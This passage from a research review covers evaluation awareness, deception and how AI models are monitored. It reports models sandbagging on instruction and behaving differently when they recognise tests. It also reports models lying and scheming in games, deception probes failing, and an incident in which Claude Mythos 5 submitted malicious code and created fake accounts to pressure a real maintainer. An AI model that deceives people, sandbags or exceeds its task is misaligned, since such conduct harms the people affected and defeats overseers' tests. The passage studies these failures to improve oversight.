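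Evidence that the signal affects behaviour is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to sandbag on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with their probe recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83 per cent. They suspect that the model was not using the representation their probe found when it followed the instruction to sandbag.

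In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained probes on passages of models' written reasoning, labelled by whether they showed awareness of being tested. The probes classified new passages with 93 to 95 per cent accuracy. One model, QwQ, carried out its instructions in 39 per cent of unaware cases and 16 per cent of aware ones. Abdelnabi and Salem think it did so more often in the unaware cases because those tasks were less harmful, not because it behaves better when it believes it is being tested.

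Results from different training stages hint at an early signal. Heidari and colleagues examined Olmo 3 models after pretraining and after each later stage. The probe could already separate the two kinds of prompt after pretraining, and it did so better after training on example answers. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with any sign of awareness was 0.9 per cent after pretraining, 3.4 per cent after training on example answers, and 6.1 per cent after training for step-by-step reasoning.

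An early warning would need an internal signal that appears before a model openly mentions a test. But the comparison includes only one checkpoint from pretraining, so it cannot show when the signal formed. A model at that stage might also say little about tests simply because it has not yet learned to answer as an assistant. Real conversations and honesty tests also differ in subject and style, and a model learns to distinguish these whether or not it knows what a test is.

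### Frontier models that mention the test

Evaluation awareness is already a practical problem in the most capable models. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered the problem while investigating an incident from July 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

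The institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two beliefs that distort tests in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in the real world, so the test overstates the danger. A model that recognises that its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, so the test understates the danger.

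Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the later models did so far more often. The researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement reflects better alignment and how much reflects better recognition of the test.

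A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2 per cent. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls by three quarters, to 0.5 per cent, even though the successor would behave no better in real use.

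Awareness of simulation also rose in successive OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 wrote in less than 10 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These models differ in much more than size, so the figures are not good evidence for the power law.

A model's statements about its situation can also be wrong. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models stated they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of real internal use. A detector of such statements would therefore sometimes flag real use as a test.

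Even when a model describes its situation correctly, it may not act on that description. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, including that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm someone real, but it continued the attack in every run. A probe could therefore measure the model's view of its situation perfectly and still fail to predict what the model does.

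One response to evaluation awareness is to make tests more realistic. In April 2026, AISI warned that rising evaluation awareness called for caution in interpreting its own sabotage results. That month, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described simulated transcripts that models could not reliably tell from real deployment. Such transcripts would also be a harder and fairer test of the probes, which could no longer succeed by recognising the format of a test.

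## Strategic deception: from an internal signal to dangerous conduct

A model that can track what people believe might use this ability to teach, write fiction or deceive. Treating a belief-tracking circuit as a warning of deception therefore assumes that the model can also deceive people and will do so.

### Why deception seems to need theory of mind

Suppose a burglar asks a householder where the jewellery is. To mislead him deliberately, the householder has to understand that the burglar doesn't know where it is, that he will search wherever he believes it is, and that a false answer can change that belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that Hagendorff tested language models on a similar burglar scenario.

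Wimmer and colleagues argue that a deceiver needs this kind of understanding. Their argument is convincing for planned deception, but a model could get through the burglar scenario with a cruder rule, such as naming the wrong room whenever a villain asks. That rule would fail if the burglar expected a lie or had already looked in that room, and belief tracking matters most in such cases.

Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, want safety testing to include theory of mind for this reason. They gave open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI three kinds of question about stories. The easiest were about what a character knew, the next about a character's state of mind, and the hardest about what one character thought about another's mind. Some of the hardest stories involved a character hiding an inconvenient truth. Reading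 comprehension had improved across the models, but their scores fell as the questions about minds got harder. Post-training improved comprehension but tended to lower accuracy on the hardest questions.

Aoshima and Akiyama conclude that none of these models was capable of scheming. That doesn't follow, because a model can do badly on such stories and still tell simple, effective lies.

Theory of mind is also not enough for deception. A deceiver needs a goal that the false belief would serve, a plan for creating that belief, and enough consistency to maintain the story, and it has to choose deception over honesty. GPT-5 already passes simple false-belief tests almost perfectly, so every leading model would probably have triggered an alarm for basic belief tracking by now, whether or not it deceives people. A useful signal for the next model would have to come from something that develops later,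 such as mechanisms for using a person's beliefs to plan.

### Capability and propensity

Researchers distinguish a model's capability to deceive from its propensity, meaning how likely it is to do so when it has the chance. For any one kind of opportunity,

rate of successful deception = chance that the model tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

The first factor is propensity and the second is capability. This invented example shows how each can change:

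| Invented case | Model tries | Attempts succeed | Successes per 1,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 10% | 1 |
| New ability, same inclination | 1% | 95% | 9.5 |
| Same ability, stronger incentive | 80% | 95% | 760 |

The formation of a circuit could plausibly warn of the change from the first row to the second, because a new ability may need a new circuit. The larger change, from the second row to the third, may happen without one, since a different system prompt or a short period of further training could cause it in a finished model. The monitor that Nghiem's team built tracks drift along directions for traits such as honesty, so it is closer to a measure of propensity.

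A gain in the capability to deceive might also lead to a higher propensity later in training. If reinforcement learning rewards outcomes that deception helps to achieve, a model whose lies succeed more often will get more reward for lying.

### Games that reward lying

Models from 2025 could already lie effectively in simple games. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) paired GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B with victims from other model families. In one game, Maya, a restaurant consultant, advises Alex, a tourist who wants authentic food. Maya knows Luau is the authentic restaurant, but its rival Coco would pay her a 20 per cent commission. She succeeds if Alex chooses Coco.

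Pham varied how far Alex trusted Maya and whether they could see records of past consultations. When the prompt told Maya to scheme, most of the models succeeded nearly every time, though GPT-4o succeeded less often in some conditions. When the prompt left the choice to Maya, the models differed much more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 85 per cent of games when Alex trusted Maya fully and they had a shared history. In some conditions GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama schemed in no more than half of games, but when they did, they succeeded 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Because these models were able to scheme even in games where they did not, a measure of capability would have been a poor guide to their conduct.

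In Pham's second game, one model evaluates another for safety, and the second can confess to being misaligned or deceive the evaluator. All four models chose deception every time, and all except Llama always succeeded. However, the prompt told the model that insecure code had infected it and made it misaligned with human values, and offered points for different outcomes. A model that lied may therefore have been playing its assigned role. The evaluator was also always GPT-4o or Llama 3.3, so the high success rates may be due as much to how easily those two models are fooled as to the other models' skill at deception.

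*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of models with a hidden-role game. Each model joins a pre-written transcript of a party game at round six, as the secret leader of one team. The other players demand to know which side it is on. A rule forbids lying, but the incoming president can pardon anyone who breaks it. If the model tells the truth, it will probably lose the game.

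All 38 models lied at least once, but one lie was enough to count, and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies in 10 per cent of trials has a 96 per cent chance of lying at least once in 30 trials, but only a 19 per cent chance in two. Bluffing is also the normal way to play such a game. When the researchers changed the teams to snails and slugs to remove the political theme, all six models they tested still lied, but the incentive to bluff was the same.

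A real incident is better evidence of propensity, because the target isn't a character in a game. In the British test where Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, the evaluators had asked it only to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

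XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether later Claude models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. Finding a belief-tracking circuit would do little to settle this, since both the older and newer models can presumably track what a maintainer believes.

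### Theory of mind and persuasion in the same model

If deception grows out of theory of mind, models that are better at one should usually be better at the other. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to both in OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

Their game has three policy proposals, A, B and C, each with three effects, for a total of nine facts. The persuader wants A and knows all nine facts. The target initially prefers C and doesn't know four of them. Learning a certain two of those four would make A look best to the target, but learning all four would lead the target to choose B. So the persuader has to reveal the right two and withhold the other two. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in one version of the game, but has to find out by asking in the other.

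Guessing rarely works. If a persuader names six of the nine facts at random, with repeats allowed, and either of the other two missing facts spoils the attempt, the chance of success is

(7/9)⁶ − 2 × (6/9)⁶ + (5/9)⁶ ≈ 7.5%

The first term is the chance that the persuader avoided both harmful facts, and the rest removes the cases where they failed to name both useful ones. Moore and colleagues got the same figure from a simulation.

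The first target was a simple bot that answered questions truthfully and changed its mind only if the facts it learned favoured another proposal. When o3 could see the bot's knowledge and values, it succeeded 65 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for people. The order reversed when this information was hidden. In a second experiment, people played the target, using values that the researchers had assigned to them. The table gives success rates with the target's knowledge and values hidden:

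| Persuader | Against the bot | Against a person |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6% | 51% |
| People | 29% | 34% |

Against the bot, o3 asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game versus 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). It did no better than a persuader choosing facts at random, but against people it succeeded about half the time. Moore and colleagues think it relied on rhetoric more than on a plan based on what the target knew. In a third experiment, o3 also did better than human persuaders at changing people's real opinions.

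The two scores did not move together here, but there are other possible explanations. People may have volunteered information that the bot would not have provided unprompted, which would have let o3 use their beliefs without asking about them. Moore and colleagues also mention limits in multi-step planning or working memory as possible reasons for o3's failure against the bot. The advantage of o3 over human persuaders in the table could be due to chance, because each percentage in the second column comes from only 43 or 44 games. The researchers discarded 182 of their 413 trials because the person playing the target started with the wrong choice.

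Testing one model can reveal a mismatch between two abilities, but not whether they rise together as models improve. In the earlier study, GPT-5 was better than people at creating false beliefs through actions and Claude Opus 4.1 was worse, which suggests that later models differ a good deal. Researchers could test directly whether the abilities rise together by giving both of Moore's tasks, along with false-belief stories, to a series of checkpoints.

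The worry for a monitor is that a model could become good at persuasion with little planning about beliefs, and so without forming the circuit that the developer was watching. Moore's game also suggests a behavioural signal to compare with any circuit, namely whether a model starts asking what its target knows before deciding what to reveal.

Ordinary deception tests would probably miss the skill in this game, because the persuader misleads by leaving things out. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues examined test false statements, but only nine test omission, and only three deal with statements that are true but misleading.

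### Features labelled "deception"

If behaviour is an unreliable guide, we might look for deception directly in a model's activity. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, each ideally with one meaning. An AI model usually labels each feature based on the passages where the feature is most active.

DeLeeuw and colleagues checked whether features with labels related to deception or secrecy became active when a Gemma model lied in their game. The features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most cases. Only one feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

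They then adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. Even with these features at their lowest setting, the model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was secretly the leader of the Slugs. The same tool did work on topics. For example, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

A likely explanation is that the labels describe text about deception. A news story about a fraud contains words such as "lied" and "betrayed", whereas someone telling a lie usually avoids them. The experiment shows only that searching the labels for the word "deception" didn't find an internal signal for lying, and the model may still have one. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary.

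They had more success without labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared its internal features when it made the trade and when it refused. The two groups separated clearly on a plot. But the features that differed most were about quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These could reflect the text's subject matter, and a model that openly makes an illegal trade isn't necessarily deceiving anyone.

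### Probes that confuse truth with the expected answer

Probes for deception looked very promising in 2025. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Goldowsky-Dill et al. in which probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions detected new kinds of strategic deception with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. Two later results were below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. One 2026 study found an average of 0.376 after reinforcement learning, even though the training was not designed to defeat the probe. Another reported 0.374 when models were prompted to deceive.

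*The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests that some probes for truth have learned something else. Suppose researchers train a probe to recognise true statements, using only examples in which a model follows instructions to answer honestly:

| Instruction | Is the statement true? | Should the model answer "true"? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | Yes | Yes |
| Answer honestly | No | No |
| Answer falsely | Yes | No |
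| Answer falsely | No | Yes |

In the first two rows, the last two columns match. A probe trained on those rows can't tell whether it is supposed to learn what is true or which answer the instructions require. In the bottom two rows the columns are opposites, so

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1

If the probe has learned to recognise the required answer with an AUROC of 0.95, its AUROC for truth will be only 0.05 when the model lies, even if the model still represents the truth accurately.

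The remedy is to train the probe on honest and deceptive examples together. The researchers also randomised the symbols the model used for its answers. Probes trained this way reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, where those trained only on honest examples scored near zero. The result is encouraging, but the method requires reliable examples of deception. Developers can produce those by telling a model to lie, but they don't know whether spontaneous deception will look the same inside the model.

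The internal signal may also differ between kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance, far more than the training data or the choice of layer. The best single probe improved on the baseline AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. In tests on artificial data, specialised probes often did better than the baseline when the researchers knew the type in advance, but a developer worried about an unfamiliar type wouldn't have that knowledge.

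When deception is rare, even a very good probe will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest answers. Among a million answers, it would catch 95 deceptive ones and flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. The probe might still help investigators decide which answers to read first, but it detects deception as it happens. Nobody has shown that such a probe's score rises before a model becomes able to deceive.

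### What developers and evaluators do now

Developers mostly look for dangerous abilities with behavioural tests. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's method for abilities that people could misuse. The company sets a test score that would indicate danger, forecasts when models will reach it, and prepares protections in time. Detecting an internal precursor could improve that forecast. Their plan also assumes that general capabilities won't jump sharply when computing power and research effort increase gradually. That assumption could hold even if one narrow social skill appeared suddenly.

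Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separates what the company's models can do from what they are inclined to do. Its first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims address whether the models are misaligned, including in ways the company hasn't discovered. Anthropic concedes that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts. It also concedes that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which is the problem an early warning is meant to solve.

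In that report, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to SiliconANGLE, the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It therefore revised its estimate only after harmful conduct had occurred.

In October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). As a best guess, the reviewers agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

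This makes capability forecasts more important. If the main reassurance is that models can't yet do enough damage, it will no longer hold once they can. The review was also fairly limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

Other work looks for conduct that has already happened. After three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic found a fourth that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

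Evaluators also compare developers and incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it was. Separating the two measures is useful because an agent can go far beyond its task without hiding anything.

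Internal evidence has begun to appear in system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an example from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that an internal sign that the model recognised the test was connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

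This goes further than asking whether a probe can read something, because the score requires a connection to what the model did. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether recognising the test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The readings also come from finished models, so they don't show whether the internal signs formed before the behaviour they accompany.

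### What a frontier training run lacks

Howe's forecasts of copying depended on conditions that developers can't easily reproduce for deception in a frontier model:

| The small experiments had | A frontier run has |
|---|---|
| Thirty runs that differed only by chance | Usually one full-sized run, with new data and methods each time |
| 33 blocked runs for counting false alarms | No known way to block deception without changing much else |
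| A known precursor, the previous-token head | No component shown to form before deception |
| Public checkpoints for checking the order of events | Checkpoints that developers generally keep private |

Experiments on small models can supply some of the missing evidence. A developer could train many of them with different random seeds and suppress a suspected precursor in some. But this works only if the ability appears in models small enough to train repeatedly, and even ordinary false-belief stories were too hard for every Pythia model. Deception also has no exact definition of success like the one Howe used for copying, and a lie in a party game is a poor substitute for one that harms somebody.

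Private checkpoints are less of an obstacle for developers, who could search their own saved models for the machinery that a finished model uses. Outsiders would then have to take the result largely on trust. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Details of how an ability forms during training could easily count as such information.

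A developer could still make a forecast that outsiders can score. Before a training run ends, it could give an evaluator the exact alarm rule, the test that will determine whether the ability has appeared, and the date it expects the ability to appear. The evaluator could then compare the forecast with the test result without seeing the checkpoints. Counting false alarms would require many such forecasts, including some for runs in which the ability never appeared.
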